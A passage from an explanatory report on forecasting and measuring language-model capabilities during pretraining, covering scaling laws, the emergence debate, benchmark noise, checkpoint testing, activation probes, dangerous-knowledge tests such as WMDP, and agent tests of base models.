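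The logarithm of the success rate changes much more smoothly. For a ten-token answer, it equals minus ten times the average loss per token, because taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum. OpenAI used this property when it forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a similar law by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If each token's loss falls as a power of model size, the success rate follows exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is model size and c is a constant that is larger for harder or longer answers. A tester who measures success rates as low as one in a thousand can use such a law to predict a rise that an ordinary test would miss.

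### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault, but Google later scored above chance by using more compute to train PaLM, a model of the same general type.

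Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring could not be the full explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't need a long string of correct tokens.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric accounted for most of the effect. They took GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems and counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong as earlier researchers had. The jump turned into a steady improvement, although the answers were the same. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.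 They also found that more than 92% of claims of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, relied on one of two metrics: exact match with the right answer, or picking the right option in a multiple-choice question. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since these are also very common ways to score such tasks.

The arithmetic result is convincing, but it doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The measures were the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so a lower score is better. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached the threshold of 2.2. However, giving each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and the models did no better than this before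 the threshold. Their scores had improved because they became less confident in wrong answers, not because they got better at identifying the right ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score to show that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared, so some of that smooth improvement may have had the same cause.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words the models produced and the range of their vocabulary. A badly chosen test score could not have caused all of these changes.

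By 2026 most of the evidence suggested that better metrics smooth out many of the jumps, especially on tasks with long answers, but not all of them. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one metric but rises gradually on another. Both metrics are useful for safety. A cyberattack that needs ten correct commands usually fails with nine, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects the real danger, while the gradual score gives more warning.

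### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

Multiple-choice answers can be a single letter, so the ten-token argument doesn't apply to them. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a different problem, which is that a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one.

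Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the rest equally among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that loss would not be enough to predict whether the model will get the question right.

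The team tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how closely each measure followed training compute on each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When the team rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to one, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy followed compute even less closely, and using the Brier score instead did not restore the lost correlation.

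Averaging over many questions doesn't make accuracy predictable from the probability of the correct answer alone. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer to one question but not another, so the effects don't reliably cancel out. To predict accuracy well, a forecaster would need to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found some regularity in those probabilities, but the probability of a wrong option could still vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer.

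### How often the forecasts fail

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

Seemingly minor choices could change the result. The 2025 team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores sooner when the team measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did when it measured loss on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which had used different models and a different number of answer options.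 Sometimes the models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. The 39% is therefore a rough guide, and the share could differ for the larger models and harder tests of late 2026.

These comparisons involve many separate models, but a developer watching one run has an easier problem because the data and architecture may stay the same. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the first 20% of a run to forecast scores on 66 tasks for the rest of it. The standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, was off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even with the true future loss as input. On MMLU its error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score of the models used to fit the curve.

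The team's own method, a small neural network, had an average error of 1.99 points. Its inputs were the model's earlier test scores and the separate probabilities of 256,000 tokens in a sample of text. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version given only the earlier scores did better than one also given the average loss. Average loss thus added little to a few early test scores, but the individual token losses behind that average did help. Developers compute these anyway and need only save them. The standard method's error was about four times higher on models with new data and architectures than on repeats of familiar runs.

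Loss on general text is an even weaker guide for comparing unrelated models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this loss to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The rank correlation with the models' actual performance was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' findings, because the 18 models came from six families and had different kinds of post-training.

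Patel and colleagues did much better by having each model read solutions written by stronger models. They recorded how uncertain the model was at every token and how highly it ranked the token the stronger model had used. Combining these statistics raised the correlation to 0.81. In a separate test on training runs, such statistics predicted scores up to 18 times further ahead in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

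The approach is promising for early warnings because it can give a useful measurement before a model can solve the task. However, it requires a written solution, which for a dangerous task could mean writing instructions that a developer wants to keep from spreading.

### Random seeds

Two training runs can use the same data and settings but differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

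As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they see a sudden jump if the run at one size happens to fail and the run at the next size up succeeds. With other seeds, they would see a steady rise. Runs still split into successes and failures when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on loss, so the metric alone did not create the split. No model below a certain size succeeded, but that size was much smaller than the one at which most runs succeeded.

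The team found a similar split in a real language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layers with random weights, and retrained it with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. Larger copies, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the format consistently. The ordinary training losses of the 80 seeds formed a single smooth peak, so runs with almost the same loss can end up with different abilities.

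It isn't clear how much this matters for the largest models, which may learn most abilities whatever the seed. Developers can't afford to train one of them 80 times to find out, so it is safer to treat a forecast from a few small runs as a probability that the ability will appear by a certain point.

### What a loss curve can warn of during a run

A loss curve can reveal faults in training, and it can also show that a model is learning faster than planned. If the loss falls well below the forecast while the data stay the same, the model is probably more capable than its compute would suggest, and the developer has a good reason to test it early. Developers can also use loss to decide when to test. If an earlier model trained on the same data began to solve a certain kind of problem at a loss of 1.8, the developer can schedule a test shortly before the new model reaches that loss.

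When the training data change, the developer can keep loss measurements comparable by using a fixed set of texts that the model never trains on. Using several sets would be better, since Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can reverse a comparison. The loss at which an ability appears may also shift, because the new data can teach the ability directly without much effect on the loss on other texts.

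The average loss is much less useful for spotting a single new ability. Suppose only one token in 10,000 depends on the ability, and the loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 1 when the model acquires it. The average then falls by just 0.0002. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 33 million tokens per step. If the losses on individual tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, chance moves the average by about 0.0003 from one step to the next. Tokens from the same document tend to be easy or hard together, so the real fluctuations are larger. A developer could average over many steps, but the loss would also fall for other reasons during that time.

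Tracking the loss separately on text that depends on the ability largely solves this problem, but the developer has to know in advance which ability to look for.

Even for a known ability, training loss may give warning very late. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that all learned to continue repeated sequences, and chose the best loss threshold in hindsight. This threshold predicted the order in which the models would learn the ability just as well as a signal from inside the network did, but it typically gave 50 training steps of warning, compared with 975 for the internal signal.

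## How are unfinished models given benchmark tests, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The training loss reveals little about any single ability, so developers also test checkpoints on benchmark questions. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes how the team tested checkpoints in Polish and English at fixed intervals, on a separate group of computers while training continued. A falling score usually pointed to a problem in the training data, and the model seldom recovered. Developers run these tests mainly to catch such problems and compare training recipes, but the scores can also show when an ability begins to appear.

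### From checkpoint to score

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so testers write each question to make the answer its natural continuation, and usually put a few solved examples of the same kind before it. Without these examples, a base model may respond to a question with another question. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared hundreds of ways to set up such tests on 26 small models. Five examples gave a clearer signal than none in 70% of its comparisons.

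The tester then scores either an answer the model writes or the probability it assigns to an answer the tester supplies. A program can check written answers by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the code. Having the model write answers is close to how people use models, but it is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and an early checkpoint may get the format wrong.

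In probability scoring, the program places each possible answer after the question and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This is much as it does for the loss, but without taking the average. Each extra token lowers the sum, so the raw score favors short answers. For example, an 8-character answer with a sum of −4 beats a 40-character answer with a sum of −12. If the tester divides by length, the scores become −0.5 and −0.3 per character, and the longer answer wins.

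The prompt can also take different forms. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each possible answer. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program scores only the letters. The model must therefore connect each letter with its option, which small models and early checkpoints often cannot do.

The tester repeats the procedure at fixed intervals, with the same questions, examples and scoring rule. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested their models every 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). NVIDIA saved a checkpoint of the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) about every 25 billion tokens.

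Keeping the setup fixed matters because changing it can reverse the result. Qian and colleagues used two reasonable setups to rank six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. The rankings were largely opposite, and the top model in one was last in the other.

The best test setup can change during a training run. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI on training a model with 30 billion weights, gives HumanEval scores under several methods of prompting and scoring, and the ranking of these methods changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The team therefore tried every available method and kept the highest score. This is reasonable for a safety test because a bad prompt can hide an ability, but it also favors results that are high by chance. If three methods are equally good and each has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about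 1.7 points too high on average.

### Why probabilities move before accuracy

When a benchmark is scored by accuracy, a model gets credit for a question only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than any other answer. Suppose the correct answer's probability is 5% at one checkpoint, 15% at the next and 30% at a third, while the most likely wrong answer stays at 35%. The model gets no credit at any of the three checkpoints, although the correct answer has become six times as likely, and then gets full credit once the probability passes 35%. A tester can see the earlier progress by averaging the probability of the correct answer over all questions.

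Qian and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing setups that differed in only one choice. They judged each setup by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance, and kept the models in a stable order. For their 26 models, which had 2 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens each, the probability of the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons and accuracy did better in 6%. In three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights and much longer training, the figures were 63% and 37%. These models were well above chance, and their accuracy rose with training at least as steadily as probability did. The multiple-choice form was also more useful in the larger models, although the cloze form still did better overall.

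A rise in the probability of the correct answer is weaker evidence of ability than a rise in accuracy. The model may only have learned what answers in a field tend to look like, which makes the wrong answers more likely too. It therefore makes sense to track both, and to treat a rise in probability as a reason for closer testing.

### One model's rise on MMLU

Ciarfaglia and colleagues tested checkpoints of their model, EngGPT2, on a fixed subset of MMLU. Early checkpoints scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The score rose steadily over three pretraining phases of 600 billion, 1.5 trillion and 400 billion tokens, reaching about 55%. That is 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Perplexity on fixed English and Italian texts fell over the same period.

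The curve shows that the model improved, but not why. The first phase of training used no data written in the style of fine-tuning examples, with problems and answers in mathematics, code and general subjects. Such data made up 13% of the text in the second phase and 41% in the third. The learning rate was constant throughout the second phase and fell almost to zero in the third. Late in the run, the score could have risen because the model had trained for longer, because the new data looked more like exam questions, or because the learning rate fell.

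### How much of a rise could be chance?

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that a tester could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that gets 30% of 500 questions right, that is √(0.3 × 0.7/500), or about 2 points. If two checkpoints each score about 30% on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.9 points, so a 2-point rise is weak evidence of improvement.

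| Number of questions | Standard error at 30% accuracy | Rise that would be hard to put down to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7.6 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,273 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 14,000 | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |

The last column assumes different questions for each checkpoint and uses the usual 5% standard. Developers normally reuse the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison because questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. If the later checkpoint gains b questions (right where the earlier one was wrong) and loses c (the reverse) on a test of n questions, the standard error of the change is roughly √(b + c)/n. On a 500-question test, a checkpoint that gains 40 questions and loses 30 scores 2 points higher with a standard error of 1.7, so the rise could easily be chance.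 If it gains 12 and loses 2, the score also rises by 2 points, but the standard error is only 0.7, and the improvement is probably real. Developers can make this calculation only if they save the result for each question.

Small benchmarks can make a trivial change look important. In one experiment for *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained a smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, including some new multiple-choice questions. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, but the contest has 30 problems, so the model solved only one more.

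Picking the best of several scores makes the error worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose among checkpoints using a 36-question test. The highest scores fell by 7 to 11 points when the team retested with 500 samples. A developer that acts on the highest score from a training run will also tend to overestimate the model, and can check the score by repeating the test with new questions.

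### Why neighboring checkpoints differ

Scores also change between checkpoints when the questions stay the same and the scoring involves no randomness. This happens because training changes the model's weights, and some of its answers change with them, often only temporarily. In *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights had scores spread over 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

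Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied how benchmark scores fluctuated in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They gave each checkpoint four solved examples per question and tested nine kinds of task, including exam questions, mathematics, reading comprehension and translation. The 13-billion-weight model improved over the whole run, but its scores kept rising and falling between checkpoints on everything except translation. Answers to many questions switched between right and wrong until late in training.

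To compare the models, the team measured the average size of the change between neighboring checkpoints, ignoring its direction:

mean total variation = (|L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |Lₘ − Lₘ₋₁|)/(m − 1)

One team measured how much a model's benchmark scores fluctuated during training by averaging the size of the change between successive checkpoints. If four checkpoints score 50, 52, 49 and 51, the changes are 2, 3 and 2 points, and their mean is 2.3, although the score has risen by only 1 point in all. The team also measured how much the answers changed, whether or not they were correct. In the last fifth of training, neither measure fell consistently as models got larger, so developers can't assume that a larger model will give steadier scores.

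To make scores steadier, Nishida and colleagues tried averaging the weights of up to 20 recent checkpoints and testing the resulting model. They also tried having the checkpoints vote on each multiple-choice question. Both methods generally worked. For the largest model, averaging weights raised the overall score from 47.7% to about 48.3% and reduced its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points. Voting takes more computation because every checkpoint in the group has to be tested.

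Averaging delays early warnings. An average of the last 20 checkpoints describes the model as it was, on average, nine and a half checkpoints ago. For the 13-billion-weight model, that is 9,500 steps, or about 40 billion tokens and 2% of the run. Part of the smoothness is also automatic, because neighboring averages share 19 of their 20 checkpoints. A developer watching for a sudden gain should therefore also look at the individual scores, and use the average to check whether a jump lasts.

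To compare two training recipes, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the difference in scores over the checkpoints from the second half of training. They called the difference stable only if this average was larger than the standard deviation of the difference across those checkpoints. This guards against relying on a single checkpoint that happened to score well, but they ran most recipes only once, so it gives little evidence of what another random seed would have produced.

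### Choosing benchmarks that can tell models apart

A benchmark with steady scores is useless if every model gets the same score. Heineman and colleagues therefore measured a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models trained with similar compute, divided by the group's average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by that model's average score. Suppose a group of models scores between 20% and 30%, with an average of 25%, and a typical model's last few checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point. The signal is 0.4, the noise is 0.04, and the ratio is 10.

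The team calculated this ratio for 30 benchmarks and checked whether small models trained on different data ranked in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. Benchmarks with a higher ratio predicted the order better (a correlation of 0.79), while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly. The team also trained 20 models with different starting weights or data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs usually also varied a lot between the final checkpoints of one run, so a developer can estimate the variation between runs from a single run.

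Adding more questions did not always raise the signal-to-noise ratio. Sixteen MMLU subjects gave a higher ratio than all 57, perhaps partly because some of the other subjects contain many errors. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Changing the score helped more. When Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with bits per byte on the correct answer, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Small models solve few of these problems, so their success rates are nearly the same, but they still differ in the probability they give to a correct solution. The change improved forecasts of a larger model's results on 73% of the benchmarks but made them much worse on SQuAD, a reading test.

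Good benchmarks may be scarce outside English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on building Portuguese models, tested many checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights. Only three of the Portuguese benchmarks, all taken from Brazilian exams, gave reasonably steady scores that rose reliably with training, and even these were uninformative until the model had been trained a lot.

A safety team should be careful about dropping benchmarks with a low signal-to-noise ratio. If no current model can do a dangerous task, every model scores near zero and the signal is tiny, but developers want a warning about this kind of task. It would be better to keep the test and add a more sensitive score, such as bits per byte on a correct solution.

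### When the learning rate or the data changes

Lowering the learning rate near the end of a run tends to improve benchmark scores as well as the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of the run therefore scores lower than it would after brief further training at a falling learning rate.

A developer can measure the difference by copying a checkpoint and training the copy with a falling learning rate, but this takes a lot of compute. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints has a similar effect and takes almost no compute. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaging checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate produced models that roughly matched those trained for another 250 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. *WSM* (2025) found no gain from combining the two methods, which suggests that they do much the same thing.

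NVIDIA tried averaging checkpoints during the run described in *Nemotron 3 Super*. The model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate for the first 20 trillion. During that phase, averaged models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. The gap narrowed as the learning rate fell and had almost vanished by the end. The reported gap is probably slightly too large, because NVIDIA tested averages over three different periods and reported the best one each time. NVIDIA estimated that using separate runs with a falling learning rate instead could have taken about 4 trillion tokens' worth of training, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

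In early-warning tests, a difference of 2 to 4 points can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Testing an averaged model alongside the latest checkpoint would show much of the gain that will come from lowering the learning rate.

Extending the curve of a model's past scores would not show what the model will learn from new data. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, on a test of writing how-to instructions. The version with a billion weights rose from 0.06 to 1.59 over all of general pretraining, then reached 6.39 after the much shorter mid-training stage. Extending the earlier curve would have badly underestimated that result. Mid-training also lowers the learning rate, so the new data may not explain the whole gain.

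NVIDIA's run is a clear example of the same problem. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data after 80% of the tokens, when the learning rate also began to fall, so the scores alone can't separate the two effects. To find out which change made a difference, a developer could start them at different times or branch off a short run with only one of them.

A model can also keep improving while its benchmark scores stay flat. In *No Second Run*, the average base-model score barely moved between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, although short fine-tuning showed that the model was still improving.

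### Predicting scores from activations

Generating written answers takes time, which adds up over many checkpoints. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this step by using an activation probe, a small network that takes in a model's activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. As the model processes a question, the probe uses the activations from every layer to predict the chance that the model would answer correctly.

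The team had a checkpoint answer each training question eight times, recorded the share of correct answers, and trained the probe to predict that share. The model then only had to read a new question once, without answering it, for the probe to give a prediction.

On a checkpoint of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher prediction to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. A prediction based on the model's loss scored 0.58. The probe did best on the programming tasks in HumanEval (0.92) and worst on MMLU (0.67).

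The probe also worked on checkpoints later than the one it was trained on. A probe that the team trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.76 at that step and 0.75 on the last checkpoint, more than 1.2 million steps later. On Apertus, a model from another developer, a probe trained at step 400,000 scored 0.74 at the end of the run. A different type of probe, which made small adjustments to the model's own weights, got much worse as those weights changed.

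With a trained probe, testing one checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47. Preparing the probe takes longer than an ordinary round of tests, because the training sets contain about 29,500 questions and the test sets about 17,500. The method therefore saves time overall only when it is used on several checkpoints. It saves the most time with models that write long reasoning, for which the team measured a speedup of more than 200 times.

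A probe with a good AUROC can sort questions by how difficult they are for the model, but it may not predict the overall score accurately. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to a checkpoint's weights. The true average score fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's prediction fell less than a third as much, from 51.6% to 45.6%.

The experiment involved a loss of ability, but a sudden gain could be just as hard to measure. If the checkpoint used to train the probe never solves a certain kind of task, the probe has no successes to learn from. The probe seems best suited to tracking an ability that has already begun to appear. Developers could run it often and rerun the full test whenever its predictions change.

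### Tests for dangerous knowledge

Tests with short, fixed answers are the easiest to run on a checkpoint. The best-known one for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge that helps in making weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses its biology section, which has 1,273 questions. That is enough to detect a fairly modest change, since the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points.

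Testers could use the cloze form early in a run, when the model may not yet understand lettered options, and switch to multiple choice later. They could also measure the probability of a correct solution to a cyberattack exercise. Other tests suit unfinished models less well, because a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory needs a model that can hold a conversation, and tests of agents need one that can use tools over many steps.

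A high WMDP score does not mean that a model can help someone build a weapon, because none of the questions, public or private, test whether someone could carry out the work. The test's developers left out 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and used them to check the public version. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after the team tried to remove the dangerous knowledge. This supports the public test as a measure of knowledge, but the evidence comes from only two models, and a score on 122 questions has a standard error of about 4.5 points at 50% accuracy.

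The clearest published case of such a test guiding pretraining is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing biology texts with possible military uses from the training data would keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights only until the models scored 50% on the public biology section of WMDP, twice the score from guessing, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. Reaching that score took 550 billion tokens, including a final stage with more specialized data. They also prepared a subset of questions that are harder to answer by shortcuts, such as picking the longest option, and another subset in cloze form.

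The team used the score to decide how long to train, but a developer that wanted to pause or investigate when the score reached 50% could use almost the same procedure. Companies may already run such tests on their own checkpoints without publishing the results.

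## Can an unfinished model be tested on tasks that need an agent?

Some of the abilities that worry developers most, such as breaking into computer systems, take dozens of steps with tools, so short-answer questions can't measure them directly. Agent tests can, but the usual scaffolds (the software that connects the model to the computer) require a chat format and a fixed layout for every command, and base models tend to get these wrong.

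A model is more likely to make a formatting error on a longer task. Suppose a task takes 30 commands and one malformed command ruins the attempt. A model that formats 99% of its commands correctly will get through 74% of its attempts without such an error. A model that formats 90% correctly will get through only 4%, however well it can program.

Real scaffolds tolerate some errors, but base models still do very badly in them. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models in an ordinary scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Five repaired none of the faults, although their post-trained versions repair between 39% and 81%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, came first with 20%, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth. Yu and colleagues suspect the base model was more familiar with agent-style text, not better at coding.

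### Questions made from recorded runs

Developers can avoid the formatting problem by turning agent tasks into exam questions. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 6,000 questions made from successful work by people and AI agents in software engineering and web research. In a typical question, the model sees a software fault and the first steps of a run that repaired it, then chooses the plan that should come next. The wrong options are plans from later in the same run, so they are sensible but premature. In other questions, the model writes the next command, which must match the recorded one exactly, or picks out the faulty lines of code. Most questions come after three solved examples.

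APTBench scores tracked the post-trained models' results on SWE-bench Verified much better than general benchmarks did. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a general benchmark, differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten base models, the average score on the software questions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the post-trained models' results.

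They also audited 1,682 of the software questions, mostly by automated review, and judged 43% of them invalid because the official answer was wrong or another option was just as good. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. It is hard to know which ability a score on a flawed test measures, though the test can still rank models well if stronger models do better on the sound questions.

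Even this kind of test can give a misleading score of zero. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights, never wrote the correct next command in a software repair, while a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights did so 18% of the time. But GLM-4.5 could write useful commands, because it repaired 16% of the SWE-bench faults in a later test that let it act on its own.

### The probability of a good next step

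A developer can also measure the probability a base model assigns to good code or to a successful agent's actions, without having the model write anything. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small experiment with a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Cursor trained it on more code using three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same kind of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss earned more reward, though three versions are too few to show how reliable the pattern is.

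Cursor used a similar measure, the probability of its own private code, when it chose a base model for Composer 2. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on it, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, which scored 83% against DeepSeek's 69% on questions about programming knowledge and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored agent benchmarks for base models because reinforcement learning can change agent abilities drastically. This is a good reason to doubt long-range forecasts from such tests, but completing a task still proves that a checkpoint can do it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also compares base models by bits per byte, on private code, internal documents and academic material.

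Much of a recorded run is routine, such as listing files, and predicting those parts well is weak evidence that a model could solve the task. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the base model's bits per byte only on the decisive step, the first code change that made the task's own tests pass. They found this step by replaying a successful run and running the tests at different points. They excluded the symbols that only format the command.

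Across ten base models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging over every step gave 0.92, while HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks, gave −0.39. In another version of the test, the base model took over just before the decisive step and had 16 attempts to finish the repair, which gave a correlation of 0.95. With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little.

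Many of the same NVIDIA researchers found the decisive-step measure less useful in another study, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Scores on this measure and several others for base models improved during mid-training, but none followed the results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide decisions about the training recipe. The two findings are compatible because a measure too coarse to choose between recipes could still detect a large jump in ability. The ten models' post-trained scores ranged from 39% to 81%, while the recipes often differed by only a few points, not much more than the variation between repeated runs.

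Ordinary questions can also work as a proxy for agent tasks. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of them to predict agent scores with an average error under 4 points, but the method first needed calibration on models with known agent scores.

Tests built from recorded runs require someone to have done the task already, so they cannot measure an ability that no person or model has yet shown. They also place the model in someone else's run, so it never has to notice and fix its own mistakes.

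### Letting a base model act

*APTBench* described full agent tests of base models as "not feasible". A year later, a team led by the same researcher, Qin, published a way to run them. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents the run as a document for the base model to continue, without changing the model's weights.

Each step in the document begins with a heading in Markdown, a simple text format that programmers often use for notes. The model writes its thoughts under the heading, then a command between two XML tags, labels in angle brackets that mark where the command starts and ends. After the model writes the closing tag, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output between another pair of tags, and has the model continue. The run ends after 30 steps, or sooner if the model submits its work or gets stuck.

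When the base model takes over, the document already contains three steps from a post-trained model's run on the same task. Every base model gets the same three steps. They show the format and may include exploring the files, but the team checked that they did not reveal the repair.

Base models often submit before changing any file, or repeat the same command. The first time either happens, the scaffold rejects the action and adds a short hint, such as a suggestion to try another approach. If the model makes the same mistake again, the run ends. The scaffold never writes any part of the solution.

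Qin and colleagues ran each task eight times and reported pass@k and the number of tasks that the model solved in all eight runs. Six open base models repaired between 7% and 38% of the SWE-bench faults at the first attempt. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base had repaired 20% in the ordinary scaffold used by Yu and colleagues. It repaired 34% with an adapted version of SWE-agent and 39% with an adapted version of OpenHands, both common scaffolds for software tasks. The method also worked for command-line tasks, with first-attempt scores of 12% to 27%, and for web research, with first-attempt scores of 15% to 29%.

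Eight runs of 500 tasks, at up to 30 steps of 2,048 tokens each, produce at most about 246 million tokens. Generating them takes little compute compared with pretraining, though the developer also has to run the software and its tests thousands of times. For a dangerous task, ASAP requires a safe environment, a way to grade the result and a few opening steps, but not a complete recorded solution.

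### Five stages of one training run

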